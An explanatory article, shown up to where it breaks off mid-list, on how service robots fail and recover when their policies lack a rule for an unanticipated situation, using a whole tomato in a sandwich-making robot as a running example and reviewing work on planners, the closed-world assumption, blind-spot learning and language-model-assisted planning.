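# How Robots and Their Users Handle Missing Rules and Unanticipated Situations

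## What a missing rule is and how it makes a robot fail

Service robots fetch, carry, cook, clean and guide people in homes, hospitals, museums and streets. Each one acts on a policy, which maps the situation the robot perceives to its next action. A policy may be a list of written rules, a plan or a trained neural network. MIT EECS's news page *Robotic helper making mistakes?* defines a policy as "a set of rules" even where a generative model has learned the behaviour. Designers make a policy for the situations they have in mind, but sooner or later the robot will meet a different one in its deployment environment, the actual kitchen or street where it works. A missing rule is a gap in the policy, which has no instruction, or no suitable one, for the situation the robot is in. Better design can narrow such gaps but, as *Expect the Unexpected* (2021) argues, it will never remove all unexpected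 failures.

### A whole tomato

Take a robot arm that makes tomato and cheese sandwiches. The case is an illustration, not a reported experiment. Five rules make up the whole policy:

1. If the board is empty, put a slice of bread on it.
2. If bread is the only layer and a tomato slice is in the tray, put the tomato slice on the bread.
3. If tomato is the top layer, put a slice of cheese on it.
4. If cheese is the top layer, put a second slice of bread on it.
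5. If the second slice of bread is on top, announce that the sandwich is ready.

One morning the tray holds a whole tomato. Rule 2 has the precondition "the tomato is sliced". A precondition is a fact that must be true before an action can work. The result depends on how the robot checks this precondition.

If the camera software can tell a slice from a whole tomato, the robot halts because no rule applies. Rule 1 no longer applies because the bread is already on the board, rule 2 does not apply without a slice, and rules 3 to 5 concern sandwiches with more layers. The arm stops over the bread, which wastes some time but does little other harm.

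Suppose instead that the software has a single label, "tomato", for both slices and whole fruit. Rule 2 now applies when it should not. The arm sets the whole tomato on the bread, then follows rule 3 and adds cheese. Eventually something rolls off the stack.

A programming shortcut can make matters worse. Checking every layer by camera takes time, so a programmer might tie rules 3 to 5 to the arm's movements instead, so that the robot fetches the cheese once the tomato movement has ended. The fingers, set for a thin slice, push the tomato aside and close on nothing. The movement still ends on schedule, so the robot continues and announces a tomato sandwich, although the tomato is missing. This is called a silent failure because the robot does not notice it and carries on or reports success. A robot that does notice a failure may notice it late. *Automatic Failure Recovery for End-User Programs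 on Service Mobile Robots* (Hammond, Biswas and Guha, 2019) notes that when a person has to do something for the robot and the robot cannot observe the action directly, several more steps may pass before it detects that the action was wrong.

### The same gap in a script, a planner and a trained network

Scripts run in a fixed order, and a gap in one can be very hard to see. *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of how people program a simulated household robot, includes a tutorial in which the reader builds a short script. The robot goes to the kitchen, picks up a toy if one is in the room, goes to the playroom and puts down the item. An IF without an ELSE does nothing when its condition is false, and then the next line runs. In the tutorial the toy is always in the kitchen. If it were missing, then on a literal reading the robot would drive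 to the playroom empty-handed and finish its program with no sign of a problem.

Some programming tools for end users (people who use a robot without being robotics specialists) do not let them write exceptions. *Distill* (2026) describes tools that restrict users to one line of steps, with no branching or looping. A robot that follows trigger-action rules, such as "If the resident asks for more water, give it to them" in a care home, stays idle when no trigger matches. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024) notes that each such rule stands in isolation, so users cannot express a sequence of events.

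A planner works out the order for itself. It receives a goal and a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that leads from the present state to the goal. For the sandwich, two of the entries might be:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slice(tomato) | whole(tomato), holding(knife) | sliced(tomato) |
| Place(tomato, bread) | sliced(tomato), on(bread, board) | on(tomato, bread) |

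When the planner has both the Slice action and the "sliced(tomato)" precondition of Place, and a knife is within reach, it handles a whole tomato by putting Slice before Place. A missing action stops the robot. Without Slice, the planner finds no plan and the robot halts. A missing precondition instead lets the robot go ahead wrongly. If Slice is present but Place lacks "sliced(tomato)", the planner returns a plan that is valid under the rules it has but puts the whole tomato on the bread. *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (2018), in which non-specialists taught actions to a Baxter robot, reports a real case where an action that places an object in zone A lacked the precondition "zone A is empty".

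Classical planners also rely on the closed-world assumption, which *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022) explains as complete domain knowledge, meaning that the robot already knows every true statement. Cutting fits this assumption less well than most kitchen actions do, because it destroys one object and creates several. *Robots Reasoning with Cuts and Connections*, which uses pizza as its example, develops the representation this requires, in which objects can appear and disappear as the robot works.

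Language models that plan in words can leave out a necessary action even when it is available to them. *Robotouille* (2025), a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks, includes an example similar to the tomato case, in which an agent assembles a cheese and chicken sandwich without first cooking the chicken. Its error analysis distinguishes agents that wrongly believe the ingredient is ready from agents that never consider preparing it. Both errors produce the same sandwich, but better perception would help only with the first.

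A trained network has no list of rules to inspect. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements, has no written condition that can be false, so it has no natural point at which to halt. One remedy is to sample several proposed movements and intervene when they disagree. *RESETTLE* (2026) tests this kind of monitor and reports failures the monitor missed. In one run, the robot put the butter down outside the basket. In another, a bowl caught against a drawer and the robot carried on. The proposed movements stayed consistent in both runs, so the monitor never triggered. Agreement among a network's proposals is therefore weak evidence that any of them suits the situation.

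An observer can't always tell from the outside whether a network lacks a rule. In one task in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a robot has to portion two breads and two sausages onto two plates. Running a trained policy called XR-1, the robot finished one plate, put bread on the other and never went back for the last sausage. In a different episode, it stalled with both sausages still in the bowl. Training may have left a gap there, or the network may have failed at a task it had mostly learned. The gap is clearer in a case that Josh Merel of Fauna Robotics described to Manufacturing Dive. A trained policy for getting a robot up off the ground mostly worked across different floors until the robot encountered one office's high-friction, textured carpet. The company then bought several carpets to find out which ones caused trouble.

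### Slips, faults and vague requests

An execution slip is a failure in carrying out the right action, such as dropping an object, and doesn't involve a missing rule. *HexaShell* (2026) describes one that happened while an AI agent that writes robot code was making toast. The agent specified a grasp angle just out of the arm's reach, so the arm moved to the nearest pose it could reach, which tilted the bread by 5 degrees. The second slice shifted in the robot's fingers, stopped 13 mm too high in the toaster, and fell onto the counter while the agent was straightening it. Another slice took its place, and the robot needed eleven attempts to pick up the fallen one.

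A rough test for telling a slip from a missing rule is whether the same action, done more carefully, would have worked. More care would have got the bread into the toaster, but it would not have turned a whole tomato into a slice. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from deviations in execution, similarly defines a state as recoverable if the original instruction and success criterion remain valid and some other policy could still complete the task. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a slip can create a situation that no rule covers. A plain toast-making script, for example, would have had no instruction for bread lying beside the toaster.

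With a sensor fault, the robot's rules may be good, but it applies them to a false picture, as when a smeared lens makes a whole tomato look like a slice. If the camera works but its software has only one word for whole and sliced tomatoes, the problem is closer to a missing rule, since cleaning the lens would change nothing. Broken hardware is also different from a missing rule. *RoCo* (2023), on robots that coordinate by talking to each other, includes a test with a vegetarian sandwich containing tomato, in which one robot's gripper unexpectedly stops working but the recipe still covers the food on the table.

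Ambiguous instructions leave the robot with too many suitable actions. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) gives the example "please bring me a drink", which either tea or soda would satisfy. "Add a tomato slice" has only one meaning, but the robot has no way to comply. Sometimes the instruction supplies the rule that would otherwise be missing. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) includes a task in which the robot is asked to put a doll on an empty plate or, if there is none, in an empty bowl. Testers then drop something onto the plate mid-task. Without the second half of the request, the robot would have no instruction to follow at that point.

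### Where the 2018 taxonomy puts it

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) merged several earlier classifications into one that later work still uses. It defines a failure as "a degraded state of ability" that makes behaviour depart from what is ideal, normal or correct. A fault causes an error, which is a state of the system, and the error causes the failure. For example, poor lighting (the fault) upsets face recognition (the error), and the robot fails.

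Their main division is between technical and interaction failures. Technical failures come from hardware or from software, and the software branch splits into design, communication and processing failures. Interaction failures arise from uncertainties in dealing with the environment, other agents and people. They include breaches of social norms and human errors, among them slips such as pressing the wrong button. (A slip in that list is the person's; an execution slip, as used here, is the robot's.)

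The whole tomato example fits several of these categories. It is a design failure because a programmer left out a rule. The review also describes an earlier scheme that counts incorrect logic due to "bad assumptions or unforeseen conditions" as a processing failure. But the trouble came from the state of the kitchen, which seems like an interaction failure, and if the robot's owner wrote the rules, it was a human error too. The same event can be classified differently depending on who wrote the rules or where one starts looking for the cause.

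The definition also fits awkwardly, because the sandwich robot's abilities have not degraded. Honig and Oron-Gilad do intend their definition to cover failures that people only perceive. *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) treats perceived failure as a separate perspective, in which a user can experience an error even while the hardware and software are technically working correctly. That describes the halted arm well. Lee and colleagues' test scenarios, drawn from the 2018 categories, show a related problem. They classify an obstacle beyond the robot's physical abilities as a hardware failure, though an arm can be too weak for a job without being broken.

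The review describes an older scheme by Ross and colleagues that sorts errors by how the robot can recover. In an anticipated error, the robot backtracks through its plan and takes another course of action. In an exceptional error, the existing plan doesn't work, but the robot can make a new one. In a socially recoverable error, the robot needs help from others before it can continue the original plan. In an unrecoverable error, nothing gets the robot going again. Sorting errors by recovery seems more useful for missing rules. The whole tomato is an exceptional error for a robot that can slice and a socially recoverable one for a robot with a willing person nearby.

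### Four stages of recovery

Recovering from a missing rule involves noticing the problem, diagnosing it, getting past the obstacle and learning from it. Most of these steps are old ideas. *Reliable real time robot operation*, written with industrial robots in mind, has the robot monitor its sensors during a task and pause when it detects a failure, while a separate system determines what happened and how to recover. *Recova* (2026) is a modern version that includes all four steps. A monitor tracks the trained policy and triggers recovery skills, a human operator gives a demonstration when neither the policy nor a skill can make progress, and new failures guide the development of further skills.

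A robot has to **notice** a failure before it can respond to it, which is why silent failures do the most damage. It can compare the camera image with the result the action should have had, or watch the people around it. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023) proposes using human reactions to detect failures. If a person stares at a tomato that the robot has put on a slice of bread, for example, the robot may have made a mistake.

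The robot has to **diagnose** the failure by finding the precondition that does not hold. *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024) uses a language model to suggest possible reasons for an error and then, given the unmet precondition, an object that would help. In one of its examples, the robot fails to take a hot sandwich out of a microwave because it lacks a heat-resistant gripper. The diagnosis can also be wrong. If a sandwich robot fails because its tomato is not sliced but concludes that the tray is empty, it will fetch another whole tomato.

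There are at least six ways to get past the obstacle in the tomato case. Some are robot-led, meaning the robot finds a way to continue without human help, and others are user-led, meaning a person supplies the missing object, action, information or rule.

- *Cut it.* The robot needs a knife, a slicing action and permission to handle a blade near people. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) has a language model suggest missing steps from a fixed list that includes Slice. If slicing were not on the list, no amount of reasoning would add it.
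- *Substitute something.* Sliced cucumber might do. Agostini, Aein and colleagues, in *Using Structural Bootstrapping for Object Substitution in Robotic Executions*, give the human examples of a knife used as a screwdriver and a book as a cutting board. The robot must know what the original object was for.
- *Ask for information.* "Are there slices in the fridge?" The robot can do the rest.
- *Ask a person to cut it.* The robot then resumes at rule 2. In *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks* (2023) the robot goes further: it identifies the action it lacks and a person demonstrates it, so that the robot gains the rule as well.
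- *Leave it out.* *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* begins by asking how important the failed step is. A cheese sandwich may be acceptable, provided the robot tells someone. Otherwise it has reproduced the false report.
- *Stop.* *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) expects its agent to recover when a valid alternative exists, and to refuse or ask for clarification when none does.

A robot has to keep what it learns from a failure, or it will have the same problem with the next whole tomato. In *Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction* (2023), a language model rewrites the record of a flawed interaction. After the robot had offered salad without dressing, the improved version had it serve the oil with the salad right away. Deciding how widely to apply a lesson is harder. "Slice a whole tomato before placing it" will work for years, and probably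 for cucumbers too, but "ask whoever is in the kitchen to cut it" fails when no one is there.

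## Theory: why designers cannot list every situation

Adding the precondition "the tomato is sliced" fixes only one of the problems the sandwich robot may face. It doesn't cover slices that have frozen together, gone mouldy or stuck to the tray, and a designer who adds those conditions will probably find another that is missing. Explanations of why the list stays incomplete, and of what a robot could do about it, come from logic, machine learning and the study of organisations. Some have much more evidence behind them than others.

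### The qualification problem

In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other. A program that has to establish every such condition before acting will hardly ever act, and anyone can still think of a condition it has not checked. A longer list therefore delays the robot further. A sandwich robot, for example, might have to rule out frost, mould, glue and plastic tomatoes before it could start.

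McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, puts one open condition in place of the list. A boat will cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program conjectures that the only things that can prevent it are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. For the sandwich, the rule would read:

*If nothing prevents Place(tomato, bread), then afterwards the tomato is on the bread.*

Suppose the designer has listed three things that prevent Place: an empty tray, a missing slice of bread and a gripper that already holds something. The robot checks for all three, finds none and goes ahead, which is a mistake if the tray holds a whole tomato. If the designer adds "a whole tomato prevents Place", the conclusion that the robot can go ahead no longer follows. In ordinary logic an extra premise never cancels a conclusion, so logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. It lets a robot act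 on an incomplete list and lets designers add exceptions one at a time, but it does not show when an exception is missing. McCarthy acknowledged this limit when he called circumscription a rule of conjecture and said that its conclusions are correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

McCarthy argued against giving each exception a probability instead, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before odd possibilities occur to them, so they usually never assign probabilities. One of his examples was a sea monster that swallows the boat. His argument holds for situations the designer has not thought of, but it is less convincing for whole tomatoes, since any cook could estimate roughly how often those come up.

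The argument rests on examples and is not a proof. In a small artificial world such as a board game, a designer can list everything that might block a move, but this looks much harder for housework. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, asked 112 people on a crowdsourcing platform what might go wrong in 12 dining tasks, such as serving water. They collected 1,085 situations, about 90 per task. In one situation their robot faced, the cup it had come to fetch already held a fork, a knife and a spoon. Because the participants were imagining problems, the total shows how fast such a list grows but is little evidence of how often a robot would need it.

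### The closed-world assumption

Planners usually avoid the endless list by relying on the closed-world assumption, which the logician Raymond Reiter (1977) stated formally in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under this assumption, a program treats a positive fact as false if it cannot prove it from its database. In one of Reiter's examples, a small school database has four teachers, *a* to *d*, and lists only *a* and *b* as teachers of student B. In ordinary logic, a query for the teachers who do not teach B returns nobody, because the database contains no statement that *c* and *d* do not. With the closed-world assumption, the same query returns *c* and *d*, as most people would expect. The assumption also leaves much less to write down, since the false facts about any subject far outnumber the true ones.

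In return, the database must have no gaps. Reiter thought this reasonable for most applications. It is reasonable for an airline's list of flights because the airline decides which flights exist, but no one has that control over what is in a kitchen. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) identified a companion assumption that is equally important here, domain closure, under which the objects in the database are the only objects that exist.

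Take again the planner that has no Slice action. Its database lists bread, cheese and one whole tomato. There is also a packet of sliced tomato in the fridge, which nobody has entered. The planner reasons as follows:

1. The goal is a tomato on the bread, and only Place can achieve it.
2. Place needs a sliced tomato. The database does not say that the listed tomato is sliced, so it is not sliced.
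3. No available action would make it sliced.
4. The database lists no other tomato, so no other tomato exists.
5. No sequence of actions reaches the goal, so no sandwich is possible.

Each step follows from the assumptions, but the conclusion is false. Without domain closure, step 4 would not follow. The planner would still have no plan, but it could not rule out more tomatoes, so the robot would have a reason to look in the fridge.

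An unlisted obstacle has the opposite effect, because the robot concludes that nothing is in the way and goes ahead.

Partial knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose the owner tells the robot, "The slices are in the fridge or the cool box." The robot cannot prove that they are in the fridge, so it assumes they are not, and it does the same for the cool box. It has now concluded that the slices are in neither place, which contradicts what the owner said. Reiter showed that this kind of contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database without such either-or statements, but people often use them when giving directions at home.

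Several newer planners relax the assumption, usually one part at a time. *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (Arnob, Merlin and colleagues, 2026) adds an action for finding objects, though its robot starts out knowing which objects are available. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) assumes that the instructions already mention any missing kind of object. Ding and colleagues review other systems that learn unfamiliar concepts through dialogue with people.

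### Blind spots

A designer who has thought of whole tomatoes still cannot write an exception for them if the robot's software has only the label "tomato present". Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem for agents that learn a policy in a simulator through trial, error and reward. In their example, a car is trained in a driving simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it cannot tell a street with an ambulance from one without, and it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over.

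More practice in the simulator would not help. Correcting the policy on the road is risky because the car perceives the same state in situations that require different actions, depending on the ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore do not change the policy, but have the agent learn where the policy is likely to be wrong.

In their model, several real states correspond to each state that the agent can perceive. Write π(*s*) for the action the agent has learned for a perceived state *s*. A teacher, whom they call an oracle, sees the real state *r* and judges the action: *A*(*r*, π(*s*)) is 0 if the action is acceptable there and 1 if it is not. Then *s* is a blind spot if

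*A*(*r*, π(*s*)) = 1 for at least one real state *r* that the agent perceives as *s*.

One bad case is enough, however many good cases look the same.

The agent learns about its blind spots from a teacher in two main ways. With corrections, the agent acts and the teacher interrupts when an action is unacceptable. With demonstrations, the teacher does the task and the agent notes each point where it would have acted differently. Either way, each observation becomes a 0 or 1 label on a perceived state.

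In an invented example, the sandwich robot perceives only "tomato present" and "cheese present", and puts whatever it perceives on the bread. The tray holds sliced tomato on eight of ten mornings and a whole tomato on the other two. The cheese is always sliced. A person corrects the robot on those ten mornings, then makes the sandwiches on ten similar mornings while the robot watches. The person cuts up the whole tomatoes and, on three mornings, spreads mustard before adding the cheese.

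| Perceived state | What is really there | 1-labels from corrections | 1-labels from demonstrations | Blind spot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato present | 8 sliced, 2 whole | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yes |
| Cheese present | 10 sliced | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | No |

A majority vote would mark "tomato present" as safe, by eight labels to two. Counting the 1-labels from demonstrations would make the cheese look worse than the tomato, because the robot cannot distinguish a preference for mustard from a warning. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this confusion action-mismatch noise.

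Their other kind of noise, state-representation noise, affects every type of feedback. A state can get several 0-labels in a row and still be unsafe, because the bad case may not have come up yet. If one tomato in five is whole, the chance of getting five sliced ones in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

To sort good labels from bad, they use the Dawid-Skene algorithm. It estimates how common blind spots are and how often each kind of state produces a misleading label, uses those estimates to revise its view of each state, and repeats until the figures settle. Suppose the algorithm has found that 20% of perceived states are blind spots and that a blind spot draws a correction one time in five. After five servings without a correction, the probability that "tomato present" is a blind spot falls from 20% to

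0.2 × 0.8⁵ ÷ (0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 8%.

A single correction would raise it to 100%, since in the model a teacher never interrupts an acceptable action.

A classifier then extends these estimates to states that nobody has labelled. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, a car with no concept of an ambulance may still register an unusually large vehicle. Blind spots are rare, so the researchers give them extra weight in training. They set a threshold so that the share of held-out states the model flags roughly matches the share of blind spots in the training data. In use, the agent follows its policy until the predicted probability of a blind spot crosses the threshold. It then asks the teacher what to do, takes that action and continues.

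The sandwich robot would ask on all ten mornings, although it needs to ask on only two. If each question causes one unit of annoyance, asking is worthwhile only when a spoiled sandwich causes more than five. A scale under the tray would let the robot tell light tomatoes from heavy ones and skip most of the questions.

### What happened in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in modified versions of two simple computer games. In Catcher, a paddle moves along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. The agent trained with good fruit only. In the test version, some fruit on the right was bad. The agent lost 100 points if the paddle was directly under bad fruit, but it could not perceive the type of fruit. In FlappyBird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The agent learned to fly high and swoop down. The test version added copper pipes. The agent lost 100 points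 for flying high at these pipes, but it could not perceive what the pipes were made of.

No people took part. The teacher was a program that had learned the test version, and it was either strict, accepting only the best action, or lenient, objecting only to the more serious mistakes.

In Catcher, the researchers scored the predictions on unlabelled states with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed blind spots and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Labels from randomly chosen states did best, at about 0.99 with a strict teacher and 0.70 to 0.83 with a lenient one, but the researchers call such feedback unrealistic because nobody teaches by commenting on random moments. Corrections scored 0.46 with a strict teacher and 0.52 with a lenient one, while demonstrations scored 0.48 and 0.27.

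They also tried reviewed demonstrations, in which the teacher goes back over each mismatch and says whether the agent's own action would have been acceptable. This gets rid of the mustard problem, so it ought to help. With a lenient teacher it lowered the Catcher score to 0.15, and in FlappyBird it was worse than never asking at all:

| Lenient teacher, FlappyBird | Reward | Share of steps on which the agent asked |
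|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never ask | −316.17 | 0% |
| Corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −373.46 | 5% |

This happens because a good player stays well away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain no examples of what to do close to it. Without a review, the agent treats every difference from the teacher as a warning, asks for help early and is steered away. After a review, it learns that its first few moves are acceptable, makes them without asking, and ends up beside the bad fruit with no example to follow. Corrections avoid this because they cover the situations the agent gets itself into. Similarly, if a cook always slices tomatoes first, a kitchen robot never sees anyone deal with a whole tomato that is already on the bread.

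With corrections, the agent closed about 58% of the reward gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14% of steps. Its reward of −125 was still far below the 12.66 for always asking. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the researchers suggest adjusting the threshold so that the agent asks more often.

### The people around the robot

A robot that asks for help needs someone to ask. *Expect the Unexpected*, by Honig and Oron-Gilad, who also wrote the 2018 taxonomy of failures, addresses this need using the theory of graceful extensibility. Woods published the theory in 2018 to explain how some complex systems keep adapting to surprises while others break down.

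The theory describes a system as a network of units, each with a limited range of possible responses. A unit that runs out of responses is saturated. Base capacity covers changes that the system already handles well, where the aim is efficiency. Graceful extensibility is the ability to extend capacity when a surprise brings a unit close to saturation. This usually happens when other units lend resources, change priorities or lift restrictions.

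Honig and Oron-Gilad treat the robot as one part of a "human-robot ecosystem" that also includes its user, bystanders, customer service, engineers and the manufacturer's managers. Their example is Maggie, aged 85, whose robot stops recognising obstacles while carrying her shopping through a mall. Its diagnostic program finds nothing wrong. Maggie could lead it home by the hand, or an engineer could run tests remotely. With better connections, a security guard could also put her bags in a trolley and store the robot, or her daughter could collect Maggie and the robot. Each option depends on a decision that someone made much earlier. For example, the daughter can take the robot home only if its designers made it light enough to lift into a car.

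They then have the robot start a fire to illustrate three ways such a network can break down. The robot may keep warning people who already know, a strategy that no longer fits the situation. Its report may pass from engineer to product manager while the fire spreads. Or it may lead people towards an exit at its usual slow speed and block everyone behind it. Meanwhile, worried owners of similar robots may jam the customer service line just when Maggie needs it.

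They derive four main strategies:

- *Know what each party can do, and extend it.* The robot should have a model of the abilities of the people around it. The company should test robots in degraded conditions and identify in advance which staff it can pull from other work.
- *Reconsider goals after a surprise.* The robot should find out whether people's priorities have changed. Designers should prefer responses that suit many failures to fixes for a single one.
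- *Coordinate.* Users and bystanders need a direct line to support, and robots from different makers need common protocols.
- *Make it easy to help.* Robots should be able to ask inexperienced people for help effectively, which includes working out whom to ask, when, and for what.

The article is a perspective piece with no new data, so its strategies are best read as proposals to test. Maggie is invented, a few real incidents come from news reports, and the recommendations draw on earlier studies. Honig and Oron-Gilad acknowledge that research on how social infrastructure affects a robot's handling of unexpected failures is scarce. The theory's premise, as stated in the abstract of an IEEE Control Systems Society lecture, is that every system has limits and regularly encounters surprises at those limits, because resources are finite and change is continuous. This is plausible, but so broad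 that observations from a single kitchen or mall could not disprove it.

They also cost money, because encouraging people to call customer service means paying for more staff, and that money could have gone into preventing failures. Privacy is unresolved too, since someone has to decide whom Maggie's robot may contact and what it may tell them.

### What theory leaves open

Theory does not predict how often unanticipated situations arise or how often robots fail in them. The qualification problem is the same whether whole tomatoes turn up every day or once in ten years, and a perceived state counts as a blind spot whether the robot's action fails there half the time or once in a million. A designer deciding whether to fit a scale under the tray needs counts of such cases from actual kitchens.

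Theory also cannot establish which recovery method works. The simulated teacher in the two games answered every question immediately and correctly, but a person in a kitchen may be on the phone, not know where the knife is, or not understand why the robot arm has stopped over the bread.

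## Robot experiments: planners that work out the missing step

Several research groups have built planners that work out which fact, object or step is missing and add it to a new plan instead of halting. This is harder for a trained policy, which has no explicit plan to repair. In the older systems, an expert wrote all the extra knowledge by hand. Most of the newer ones get it from a language model, so their designers have to stop the robot from acting on the model's bad suggestions.

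### Pizza slices and lost packages

Slicing is hard for a planner because a typical action list records that Slice(tomato) makes the tomato sliced, but not where the blade should go or what pieces will result. *Robots Reasoning with Cuts and Connections* (2016) fills this gap for a simulated robot that serves pizza. The toppings are spread unevenly and each customer wants different ones, so the robot has to cut suitable slices and arrange them on plates.

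The system has three layers. The geometric layer works out where to cut, whether two pieces touch and where to put a piece down. The middle layer holds the rules about parts and arrangements. Under these rules, a pizza can be cut into slices but not put back together, and slices fanned out on one plate count as a single "Assembly" that the robot can deliver. The task layer takes the orders and makes the plan.

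To plan a cut, the robot has to reason about a slice before it exists. The task layer therefore creates a "ghost" for each thing an order requires, even if no physical object matches it yet. The middle layer adds its own entries when it finds pieces in a recognised arrangement. Both layers must vote to remove an entry before it is deleted. In the tomato case, the ghost would be a tomato slice, and the geometric layer would then work out the cut that produces it. The short 2016 paper gives no success rates or comparisons with other systems. The system also leaves out physics, so it cannot handle a tomato that rolls away from the knife.

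In 2019, Hammond and colleagues tried to make simple programs written by non-experts recover from failures the robot cannot see. Their robot drives around a building but has no arms, so it asks people to load and unload it. A typical program sends it to the mail room for two packages, then to location A with the first and location B with the second. The user writes only these steps. A robotics expert writes a separate model of every action, which gives its precondition, its normal result and the probability that it fails unnoticed. For example, someone in the mail room may press the button to confirm that a package is in the basket when it is not.

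Suppose the person at B reports that the package is missing. The model contains two possible causes. Let *p* be the probability that the mail room never loaded the package, and *q* the probability that the person at A took it by mistake. The robot then works backwards:

P(never loaded, given that it is missing) = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.05, the result is 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or about 83%, and the robot returns to the mail room. If the values are swapped, the result is about 21%, and the robot concludes that someone took the package. It cannot undo that, so it reports the likely cause and stops. These numbers are invented, but Hammond and colleagues found the same switch in behaviour when they varied these probabilities in simulation. An expert's guess about how careless people are can therefore determine whether the robot recovers.

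When recovery is possible, the robot looks for the shortest set of earlier steps that would make the failed step possible again, and repeats only those. Hammond and colleagues caused failures on a real robot and compared the time this took with running the whole program again:

| Program | Failure | Repeating selected steps | Repeating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver two packages | Second delivery fails | 4 min 33 s | 7 min 1 s |
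| Deliver three packages | Second delivery fails | 6 min 31 s | 7 min 17 s |
| Take the lift | Someone selects the wrong floor | 1 min 31 s | 2 min 28 s |

Repeating everything is easy to beat. Hammond and colleagues point out that it would also annoy people, because the robot would try to deliver packages they already have. A stronger result is that one expert model worked for four different programs, none of which contained recovery code. The programs covered deliveries, lift rides, collecting signatures for a thesis and escorting visitors.

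The model relies on the closed-world assumption, so it covers only the failures that someone has described. In the calculation above, the probabilities of the two explanations add up to 100%, so if a courier has not yet brought the package to the building, the robot will still attribute the failure to the mail room or the person at A. The robot's remedies are also limited to repeating steps that are already in the program. A sandwich robot with this system might identify Place as the step that failed, but without a slicing step to go back to, it would place the same whole tomato again.

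### Asking a language model before acting

The text used to train language models mentions far more kitchen mishaps than an expert would ever write down. Ding and colleagues use this in COWP (short for Common sense-based Open-World Planning), in which a language model supplies missing facts and a classical planner decides what to do with them. For a robot that has to serve water, COWP works like this:

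1. The planner makes a plan from its own list of actions: find a cup, turn on the tap, fill the cup and take it to the table.
2. Before each action, the system asks the language model whether the action is suitable in the current situation, for example whether a robot should fill a cup that is dirty.
3. If the answer is no, the system adds a precondition, "the cup is not dirty", and the planner tries again. It might now find a plan that washes the cup.
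4. If the planner finds no plan, the system goes through the other objects in the room and asks whether each would do. When the model accepts a bowl, the system adds the fact that a bowl can hold water.
5. If several substitutes would work, a last question picks the most suitable one. If none would, the robot reports that it has no solution.

The researchers tested COWP in simulation on the 12 dining tasks for which they had collected situations from the public. One of these situations had a 10% chance of arising during each action, and each trial included a random half of the simulator's 86 objects. Six volunteers, all engineering graduate students, judged whether each plan did what the user had asked in a way that people would accept.

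| System | Tasks completed | Situations handled |
|---|---|---|
| COWP | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ProgPrompt (a language model writes the plan as code, with checks) | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| Planner with a fixed store of extra facts | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Inner Monologue (a language model replans after feedback) | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Closed-world planner | 44.3% | 0% |
| Language model alone | 10.2% | 0% |

The second column is the better measure of how well a planner handles unanticipated situations. The closed-world planner handled none, yet it completed 44.3% of tasks because nothing went wrong in many of the trials. When something did go wrong, COWP failed more often than it succeeded.

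COWP's successes were mostly substitutions. It handled around 70% of situations when setting the table, where the usual problem was a missing item that other tableware could replace. It handled only 18% when washing a glass, because a robot can do little about a power cut or a dry tap. A whole tomato is an intermediate case. If the planner already has a Slice action, the new precondition may be enough to make it add slicing to the plan. If not, COWP would look for something else to put in the sandwich.

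Giving the robot each situation as a written statement, such as "cup is dirty", made the test easier because the robot did not have to detect the situation itself. For a demonstration on a real robot, Ding and colleagues used a simple camera system that could detect when something was in the cup. The cup was full of cutlery, so the robot brought a bowl instead and explained why.

### Learning the precondition from the mess

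*Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024) presents LASP, a system that does not need someone to describe the situation in advance. LASP carries out its plan until an error occurs, then works out which precondition was missing. In the paper's main example, a robot has to heat milk from a bottle that cannot go in the microwave. The robot pours the milk over a sandwich because its entry for pouring does not list a container as a precondition.

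Suppose that, in the tomato case, LASP's planner has a knife and a Slice action, but its Place action lacks the precondition "the tomato is sliced".

1. *The first plan.* Nothing in the planner's knowledge rules out placing a whole tomato, so the robot puts it on the bread.
2. *The error.* The tomato rolls off. The system receives a description such as "the tomato rolled off the bread and onto the floor".
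3. *Possible causes.* A language model receives the task, the steps so far, the failed step and the description. It lists some possible causes: perhaps the bread was too near the edge of the board, or the tomato was not sliced.
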